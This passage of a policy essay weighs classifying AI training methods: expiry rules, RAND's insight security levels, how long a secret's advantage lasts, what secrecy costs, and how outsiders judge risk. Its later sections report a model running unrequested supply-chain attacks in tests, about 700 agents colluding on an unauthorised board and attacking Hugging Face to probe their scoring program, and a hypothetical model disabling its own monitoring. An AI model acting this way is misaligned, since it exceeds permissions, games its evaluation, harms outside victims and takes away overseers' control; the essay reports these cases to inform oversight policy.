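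The condition about public models also addresses the problem that Opus 4.6 caused. When a better commercial model comes out, the standard for comparison rises, and the entry stops covering work that depends on abilities anyone can buy. The eight-hour row would have covered more research every month until someone rewrote it.

### How the better entry could fail

The word "similar" is the weakest part of the draft. Two training methods are never identical, and the university's technique might produce 80% of Alder's improvement or work only on small models. An official who would be blamed for a bad disclosure could always find a difference that seemed important. The draft could define a similar effect as completing the same task with no more than twice the computing power. That would leave less room for argument, but the factor of two would be arbitrary, and testers would often need weeks to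 reproduce a paper's result before they could apply the definition.

A rival might also match the method in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their cryptographic discoveries in 2026, and a foreign laboratory could do the same with a training method. The early-release event would then never occur, and the method would stay classified until its expiry date even though the secret had lost its value. Until then, American researchers would work without knowledge that their competitors had.

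The date can also cause the opposite mistake. If Alder's method still gave a dangerous advantage after a year, the official would already have used the one extension and would have to release the method or change the guide. Changing the guide is safer, so officials might routinely rewrite the entry every year, which would turn a short expiry into a long one. A rule against ever changing the guide would be worse, because the reclassification rules make a released fact very hard to protect again.

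A leak doesn't declassify information under the president's order, so the draft requires independent publication. But if an anonymous author posted Alder's method online, the official might be unable to tell whether someone had stolen it or worked it out independently. Announcing the answer would also be risky. If a bulletin naming the university's paper reached a foreign government, it would confirm that the paper's approach worked and that the Pentagon had been using something like it.

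Public models will eventually be able to complete every task on the private list too, which would have the opposite effect to the eight-hour row. No method would then meet the trigger, so nothing new would become secret, even if Alder's latest model was far ahead at work the list didn't include. The testers would have to keep adding harder tasks, which takes time and people who understand the research. They would also have to keep the tasks secret from the companies whose models they test, because a leaked task could make Alder's advantage seem to have disappeared.

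The trigger can also come too late, because it depends on a test of a finished model. An engineer may think of a method in January, explain it to a visiting academic in February, and learn in April that it is Secret. Staff can protect a result they suspect should be classified while an official decides, but good researchers have promising ideas every week, and most come to nothing. Protecting them all would bring back the broad secrecy that the trigger was meant to avoid.

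The entry also would not apply to a company that found the same method with its own money, because the government would neither own nor control the result. The company could publish the method immediately, and the Pentagon would then have to stop keeping it secret.

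## How much secrecy protects, and for how long

The invented Alder entry would keep a training method secret for six months, or a year at most. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the method helps its owner, how soon rivals would catch up anyway, whether the owner can stop them from stealing it, and how much the secrecy slows everyone else down. Researchers have estimated some of these, but the estimates vary widely.

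### The case for tighter secrecy

By 2024 some advocates of secrecy argued that American laboratories should guard their methods as closely as the plans for a bomber or a submarine. They reasoned that a good enough method is worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger. They saw little sense in keeping advanced chips from China while engineers talked about the methods at parties in San Francisco. They also thought waiting would be dangerous, because laboratories were already working out the methods for more capable systems and a leak could do its damage years before those systems existed.

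A company has little reason to solve this problem alone. If strict security slows its research by 10%, it may lose customers to a less careful competitor. But the country might be better off if every laboratory worked at 90% of its normal speed than if a foreign rival received everything they produced.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) turned this argument into a proposal, although he is a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. For intermediate-risk models, the state would enforce secrecy about particularly sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with security clearances for staff and government audits of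 data centres. A model's category would depend on abilities such as strategic planning and making decisions without supervision.

Arnold's most practical argument is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. If the government waits until a model is clearly dangerous, the developer may have nowhere safe to keep it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, supports part of this case. It warns that if a laboratory's methods spread, the laboratory could lose a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build. The report takes no position on which methods should be secret, and notes that spreading a method can also do good, for example if it improves medical reasoning.

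### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make much use of a stolen method, whereas stolen weights are already a working model. But the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before it was published could have made all their own models much easier to use.

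A developer can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine a method this way, because the method may exist in code, a planning document, a slide for executives and the memories of the people who use it. The most valuable methods aren't necessarily the most complicated. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the central idea of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

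The experts RAND consulted worried most that employees might reveal too much in conversation or in a conference talk, take what they know to another employer, or work secretly for a foreign government. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, much like the Manhattan Project's rule that each person receives only the information their task requires.

### What five levels of protection require

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, each describing the protection a developer would probably need against a certain class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and the measures for the same level on RAND's older scale for model weights.

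| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal sensitivity labels and compartments, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
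| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Networks cut off from the outside, shielded rooms, two-person access, reviews of publications and social media |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work, no staff shared between the most sensitive compartments, living quarters on site |

Many AI companies may already meet levels 1 and 2, which require little beyond good ordinary security. Staff would notice level 3, but defence contractors already work this way. Levels 4 and 5 would change researchers' daily work. At level 4 they could not use an AI coding assistant that runs on someone else's computers. They could work remotely only from approved locations, and would have to follow strict rules on foreign travel and report certain relationships.

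At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is a serious problem for AI research because good ideas about training often depend on knowing what the data and hardware teams have learned. Even with this restriction, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the majority of the most determined state operations.

A company may need government help to reach the top two levels. It can't grant security clearances itself, and it may need officials to accredit its secure buildings, which can take years to construct. NSPM-11 already allows officials to give willing companies some help with vetting.

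The levels rest on the judgement of 20 specialists, not on trials of attacks on defended laboratories. The specialists agreed on compartments, vetting and basic security. But some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered them essential.

### How secure the laboratories are now

Leading laboratories have been tightening their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter. Anthropic told investors that people have applied for jobs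 under false identities and that it expects more attempts.

These measures may not be enough to stop a capable state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters said in a report carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify this. Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the rating uses RAND's scale for model weights. Each insight level includes the measures required at the same level for weights, so a laboratory that falls short of level 3 for weights also falls short of insight level 3.

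Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It did not think any other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

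If officials classified a training method at one of these companies, only cleared staff in approved facilities could work on it, and the company would have to move that work from roughly level 3 to close to level 5. If officials marked the method Secret without requiring those changes, honest researchers would stop discussing it, but a foreign intelligence service might still steal it.

### Working out the value of a secret

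Suppose a method lets a developer train a model to a given standard with *k* times less computing power. Ordinary progress also reduces the computing power needed, by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a rival without the method needs *gᵗ* times less than at the start, so it catches up with the method's original advantage when *gᵗ* = *k*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

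RAND uses a *g* of about 3, based on language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, ordinary progress matches a twofold gain after ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63 years (about 7.6 months), and a tenfold gain after about 2.1 years. The tenfold gain is five times as large but lasts only about three times as long, because the time grows with the logarithm of the gain.

The secret may still be useful after this delay ends. If the leader keeps improving at the same pace and its rival never finds the method, the rival stays 7.6 months behind. But if officials mainly want to keep one specific capability from a rival, such as breaking into power stations, a twofold secret gives them 7.6 months to prepare.

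Newer estimates of *g* disagree considerably. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 tests. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from 1 to 50. The result depends heavily on how much a model gains from computing power alone, which the paper could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models.

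Two other approaches give figures closer to RAND's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives about 3 from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5 from METR's time horizons, which reflect improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

The extremes are much further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6× per year for better algorithms alone, holding data and model size fixed. The high estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It is based on the models that have reached each level of capability with the least computing power so far, and depends partly on subjective weights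 for the different levels. A reply on the forum LessWrong, where the MIRI piece also appeared, argues that 60× is too high but that 3× is too low for developers who are catching up.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | What the estimate covers | Twofold gain lasts | Tenfold gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Better algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| 3 | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
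| 3.5 | METR's time horizons | 6.6 months | 1.8 years |
| 6 | The most capable models | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 60 | Developers catching up with others | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |

The right value of *g* depends partly on the rival. A rival that is behind can read published papers and train on the answers of better models, so a high *g* fits it better. A rival trying to lead with its own ideas progresses more slowly. A *g* between 3 and 6 seems a reasonable starting point. A twofold secret would then last five to eight months, though the evidence doesn't rule out a much shorter or longer period.

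### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes steady progress, but a few large advances may account for most of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at the computing scale of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. The transformer therefore improved efficiency roughly 350-fold, and everything else improved it less than tenfold, or about 1.2-fold a year.

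If Google had kept the transformer secret and nobody else had found it, these smaller improvements would have taken decades to make up for its absence. With a *g* of 3, the formula would have predicted about five years. Other researchers would probably have found something similar sooner than either estimate, but we can't tell when from an average growth rate. An official can use the formula with more confidence for a modest improvement than for a fundamental breakthrough.

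The gain from a method may also depend on who uses it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, algorithmic progress could yield only about a 20-fold gain for very small training runs, far less than for the largest ones. A stolen method might therefore do little for a small criminal group and a lot for a state with large computing clusters.

Secrecy can also change *g*. The historical figure comes from years when leading laboratories published much of their work. If tighter secrecy reduced a rival's progress from threefold a year to 1.7-fold, a twofold gain would last about 16 months instead of 7.6. This is a good argument for protecting many methods together, provided that the country's own researchers don't slow down just as much.

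Finally, the formula leaves out growth in computing power. RAND estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, this gives a 15-fold increase each year. A rival with both gains could make up for a secret method's twofold advantage in about three months and a tenfold advantage in about ten months. Limiting a rival's access to chips therefore makes the advantage from secret methods last longer.

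### Do the leading laboratories have important secrets?

The most detailed attempt to separate the effects of secret methods and computing power suggests that computing power matters more at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a broad knowledge and reasoning test came from computing power, progress shared across the field, the developer's own advantages, and factors specific to the model.

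Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The computing power behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. But developers' own advantages were large in smaller models. Microsoft's models used computing power about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, even though OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the highest score.

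If this holds for today's models, keeping methods secret would do less to preserve a national lead than having more chips. Secrecy might do more to stop groups with little computing power from building capable small models. It is also unclear how much a thief would gain from one company's recipe, since efficiency varied 41-fold between the same developers' better and worse models.

These results have important limits. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become central to the field. When they added ten as a check, computing power remained the most important factor at the frontier but explained less. They also had to rely on outside estimates of size and training data for some large commercial models. A developer's advantage may come from good engineers or careful testing, which no classification guide can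 protect.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data quality. If so, an official who classified a training algorithm but ignored how the team had selected its data could be protecting the wrong thing. A company can at least keep a finished dataset on guarded servers, although staff can still remember and describe how they made it.

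### What the open-weight lag can and can't show

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* cites the small gap as a reason to doubt that AI companies have many important algorithmic secrets, because open-weight developers stay this close with less computing power and worse data.

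In 2024, advocates of secrecy expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. Rivals were only a short time behind in 2026, which could mean that the methods leaked, that rivals invented their own, or that the methods mattered less than the advocates thought.

An open-weight developer could lag behind the leader even without secrets. Suppose it knows every method the leader knows but has half the computing power. With the 15-fold yearly growth from RAND's figures, it would be ln 2 / ln 15 years behind, or about three months. With a fifth of the leader's computing power, it would be about seven months behind. A shortage of computing power could therefore explain the whole four-month lag.

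That calculation also oversimplifies the effects of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with less computing power have more reason to try risky ideas for saving it, which narrows the gap. Developers with more can run more experiments and benefit more from methods that work best at large scale, which widens the gap. Both effects occur whether or not anyone keeps a secret.

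Followers can also shorten the lag through distillation, which lets them learn from a leader's model without discovering how the leader trained it. Fast Company Middle East describes allegations that Chinese firms have used distillation to match American models within days or weeks. In one alleged case, someone sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn what made it work so well.

Release dates also distort the comparison. Anthropic gave defenders a preview of Mythos while it held back the public release, so measuring the lag from public release would miss some of the time when only a few organisations had the model's abilities.

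Whatever its cause, the lag is still useful for setting an expiry date, because it suggests how soon anyone may be able to download a model with a capability now available only through a company's service. If a guide kept facts about such a capability secret for ten years, they would probably be common knowledge for more than nine of those years. The lag is much less useful for a training method that nobody can infer from a released model.

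### What secrecy costs the country that keeps it

Levels 4 and 5 would slow research directly. Rosen expects that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow model development and improvement. RAND's experts largely agreed that the costs would be high but disagreed about whether the extra security justified them.

Secrecy also makes researchers repeat one another's work. AI laboratories use most of the computing power they buy for experiments, according to Epoch AI, so repeating an experiment that another team already knows will fail can be expensive. Competing companies already repeat each other's failed experiments. Strict compartments would make this more common inside a single company, because one team might not be allowed to tell another what had failed.

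A classified project can normally employ only American citizens, which excludes many of the people who built the field. Some researchers who could get a clearance would prefer a job that lets them publish. Losing researchers can directly help a rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missile programme.

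Mistakes can last longer when fewer people see the work. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between making a model larger and giving it more training data. Developers who followed it built models that were too large for their data. DeepMind researchers published a correction in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from this change at 3.7-fold, which is about 14 months of progress at a *g* of 3. Publication had spread the original mistake, but it also let another laboratory test the rule and share the correction. German scientists who mismeasured graphite during the Second World War had no such help, because the Americans withheld the correct result. A closed American project could make a similar mistake and leave it uncorrected for years.

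The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, that the American government placed under secrecy orders during the same war. He found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But they also made the secret inventions harder to commercialise, and reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them.

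AI secrecy would probably have the same kinds of effects, but there is little reason to expect them to be the same size. The wartime orders hid inventions that patents would otherwise have made public. AI companies already keep many of their best methods to themselves, so classifying those methods would take less away from outside researchers. But a general training method can improve models used in medicine, engineering and many other fields, so classifying one could hold back more later work than classifying one kind of radar.

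Extra security could slow a laboratory's research enough to outweigh the protection it provides. If it slows research by 10%, the laboratory loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If it also stops a rival from stealing a method that gives a twofold improvement, worth 7.6 months of progress, the slowdown takes more than six years to cancel that benefit. If the same security slows research by 40%, the laboratory loses 4.8 months a year and the benefit is gone after about 19 months.

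The calculation favours secrecy by assuming that the rival would certainly have stolen the method and that the new security would certainly have stopped it. If the chance that both are true is 50%, the expected benefit falls to 3.8 months, and a 40% slowdown cancels it in less than ten months. A laboratory that finds a new twofold method every year has more to protect and could accept a larger slowdown.

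Before requiring level 4 or 5 for a whole laboratory, officials could test how much the stricter conditions hinder research by trying them on one team for six months. They could then compare the number and quality of the team's completed experiments with those of a similar team working normally.

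## What outsiders can know about risk when research is secret

The security measures that keep spies out of a laboratory also keep out people who want to know whether its models are safe, whether they work for a government institute, an evaluation group, a newspaper or a legislature. Classification limits what these outsiders can learn, but so far company decisions have limited it much more.

### What an assessor needs

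On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a full simulation, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other systems rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the limits of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

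An assessor who doesn't know the test conditions could misread the 29.2% figure. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off during the tests, so the figure measures what the model can do rather than what a customer could get from it. The assessor would also want to know what other failures the developer has seen, which safeguards would have caught this one, and what the developer plans to do with the model, including whether its own staff use it without the filters.

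The number of runs matters most when testers find no failures. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That limit is about 14% after 20 runs and about 1% after 300. A summary that reported "no failures observed" without the number of runs would hide this difference.

Plans matter because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that companies use their best models internally for months, and that dangerous skills appear in those models first. Fist and colleagues also want outsiders to know how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks and what has gone wrong. They would require companies to disclose how they manage risk, but let them choose whether to publish the science of AI progress.

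### Two incidents in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, disclosed that someone had attacked its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the attack. They and OpenAI all published reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

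METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that METR concluded seemed mainly intended to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Other developers could use these details immediately. A company that runs hundreds of agents at once can check whether the agents can write to any shared location and whether they can reach the program that scores them. If OpenAI had announced only that some agents had exceeded their permissions, nobody else would have known to check for these problems.

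Hugging Face could announce the attack without OpenAI's permission because it had its own records. Outside victims can't always do this. OpenAI was late in notifying Australia about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The delay didn't require a classification order, but whatever the reason for a delay, an agency that doesn't know about an incident can't check its logs or warn the people who use its services.

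According to Fist and colleagues, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require American developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That would end long delays in the United States, but an Australian agency would benefit only if someone passed the report on.

### What classification would do to each channel

Company reports are the main public source on risk, and even without classification they can give a different impression from the company's private view. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".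 METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The difference matters because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers know of this disagreement because METR could publish it. If the government had commissioned the private version and classified it, a cleared evaluator could have noticed the same difference and been forbidden to mention it.

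Independent evaluators already work under confidentiality agreements. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then a public report after the companies approved what it could disclose. Sometimes METR couldn't state that it had left something out. An evaluator who finds such terms unacceptable can refuse them and explain why. Classification would give an official the final decision on disclosure, exclude most foreign researchers, and require everyone involved to submit later writing for review.

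Government institutes could still test models. They already differ in how much they publish. AISI released its Astra figures, while the Commerce Department's testing centre has stopped publishing research and the NSA's threshold is secret. If American officials shared a classified result with AISI, British experts could check it but couldn't publish it without American consent.

Members of Congress can read classified material, but most of their staff can't. To question a result, a committee would need a scientist with the right clearance and no stake in the answer. The FRONTIER Act would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries can inform officials even if the public never reads them, provided someone in the department has the skill to challenge them.

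Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, unless the government persuades the judge that disclosure would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a bomber carrying secret equipment. The Air Force refused to give the trial judge the accident report. When a victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000, it contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about the equipment. Judges have become more willing to examine such documents in private since *Reynolds*, but a person harmed by a classified AI system could still lose because the evidence was unavailable.

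### Reporting classified wrongdoing

An engineer who thinks an unclassified model is unsafe can tell a reporter, though they may lose their job for it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But if the engineer's information is classified, giving it to a reporter may be a crime, and federal whistleblower law doesn't protect that disclosure.

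The lawful routes for reporting a classified concern lead to officials. Staff in most agencies can go to their inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the agency, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of retaliation across the government. Employees and contractors in the intelligence agencies use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can still go to the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

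The process for sending whistleblower complaints to Congress depends on officials who may have an interest in the outcome. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint that the inspector general had found credible, because the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the law's definition of an "urgent concern". Congress got it only after weeks of dispute.

The definition would cause particular trouble in AI, because many of the hardest questions about AI safety are about how much risk is acceptable. It covers serious abuses, breaches of law and false statements to Congress, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". Suppose an engineer on a classified project learns that managers have switched off a model's monitoring to save money. The engineer has a strong complaint if a rule required the monitoring, but otherwise managers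 could call the dispute a difference of opinion about acceptable risk.

Managers cannot legally punish a whistleblower by revoking a security clearance, but courts have been reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. An engineer who loses a clearance usually loses the job too, and must rely largely on the executive branch for a remedy.

### How outsiders learned about fallout

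The United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, told people living downwind that they were safe. It was more open with film manufacturers. After radioactive snow in New York State threatened Kodak's film in 1951, the commission agreed to tell manufacturers about tests in advance so that they could protect their products.

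In 1953 ranchers in Utah and Nevada lost more than 4,000 sheep. Some of the government's veterinary experts suspected radiation, but the Atomic Energy Commission announced that fallout had not contributed to the deaths, and the ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that government lawyers had deceived the court, but an appeals court overturned that decision.

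In its reassurances, the commission also focused too heavily on radiation from outside the body. Children drank milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass, and radioactive iodine from the milk concentrated in the children's thyroid glands. Harold Knapp, a scientist at the commission, calculated in the early 1960s that some children had probably received far larger doses than it had acknowledged. Officials resisted publishing his work, but a version appeared in 1963.

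Outsiders eventually found evidence of the harm in records and materials that the commission didn't control. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 left in them by fallout from several countries' tests. Joseph Lyon and colleagues used Utah's death records in *Childhood Leukemias Associated with Fallout from Nuclear Testing* (1979). They found that in the counties with the most fallout, leukaemia deaths were 2.44 times as common among children exposed during the tests as among those who had grown up before or after them. Other researchers disputed the size of the increase because the numbers were small and it started from an unusually low rate. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer nationwide. Congress approved compensation in 1990,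 39 years after the first Nevada test.

Some of the secrecy had a sound purpose, because an enemy could learn about a bomb's design from a detailed analysis of its radioactive debris. But an enemy would have learned very little from the dose measured on a street in St George, Utah, which parents needed to know. A classification guide for AI research could likewise distinguish between the technical explanation of a failure and its consequences for other people.

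AI risk may be harder for outsiders to assess than fallout because an internal failure may leave no evidence outside the company. If hundreds of agents had misled their supervisors inside OpenAI and never reached Hugging Face, the evidence would have been logs on OpenAI's computers. Outsiders would have had no independent records like the teeth and death certificates used to study fallout.

### When fewer people should see the evidence

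Publishing everything would sometimes help attackers, most clearly if it included a working method for breaking encryption. If a model produced instructions for a nuclear weapon, publishing them might be illegal, even as proof that the model is dangerous. Assessors who promise confidentiality can also get access that the public can't.

For METR's study of Anthropic, the company shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and its own estimates of progress, and let METR interview researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic would probably not have given this access to someone who planned to publish the material online.

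METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, and they listed which important kinds of evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR described.

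His argument is reasonable when applied to a list of the techniques behind the speedup, but weaker when applied to evidence of the speedup's size, if a company can provide that evidence without explaining the cause. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has published one such measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text, so a falling figure shows progress without revealing the training method.

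METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. More readers would be especially useful here. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside checks rely on a science that doesn't exist yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no agreed way to measure it. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own test procedure, but not that the procedure detects the danger.

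Cotra's objection also applies to cleared evaluators. Clearances let them see more data, which helps most when people agree on how to interpret it. An engineer inspecting a bridge can use published standards that thousands of others have tested. Ten cleared specialists judging a new kind of model would have to invent their own standard, and nobody outside the group could point out a mistake in it.

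### Four ways to share the evidence

Suppose an unreleased model disables its own monitoring in 3 of 200 internal runs, and its developer doesn't know why. The table compares four ways of handling the result.

| Arrangement | Who sees the full results | What everyone else learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared evaluators | Officials and outside experts with clearances | Nothing, unless an official releases it | Possibly never |
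| Unclassified summary | The same cleared group | The conclusion, with whatever detail officials allow | When the assessment ends |
| Delayed publication | The developer and anyone it consults | Nearly everything | After a repair or on a fixed date |
| Embedded evaluators | A small outside team, within agreed limits | The team's findings, with redactions | Weeks or months after the work |

Cleared evaluators could compare the three runs with failures at other companies and with intelligence about foreign models. They could also recommend action before the developer used the model more widely. But engineers at a rival laboratory, whose model might have the same fault, would not hear about the runs unless they had clearances too.

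An unclassified summary could reach those engineers, but it would help them only if it were specific. They would learn almost nothing from "The model showed occasional oversight problems." A short statement such as "The model disabled monitoring in 3 of 200 runs, the cause is unknown, and staff continue to use it" would be far more useful to them and would give an attacker little extra information. A classification guide could require summaries to give the type of failure, the number of runs, which safeguards were on, and whether anyone had fixed the problem. A summary, like the unpublished federal framework for reviewing models, is easier to defend if officials commit in advance to publishing it.

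Delayed publication suits faults that someone can repair. The developer could tell other laboratories now and publish the full account in 90 days. If it hasn't found the cause by then, someone else should decide whether to reveal the unrepaired weakness or extend the delay. Otherwise the developer could leave an embarrassing failure unrepaired and unpublished for years.

Embedded evaluators might find the three runs by reading the logs, without waiting for the developer to report them. This is their main advantage over the other arrangements, which all depend on somebody inside recognising a problem. It helps little if the developer controls which logs they can read.

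### The embedded-evaluator pledges so far

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". By early December Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI towards meeting its pledge.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving employee-level access to a team from METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter for safety, for example if a new design made a model's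 reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. McCandlish explained that the November study of research speed was separate from the pledge because it began earlier.

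OpenAI announced its programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He praises the choice of assessors but doesn't think the programme meets Altman's promise.

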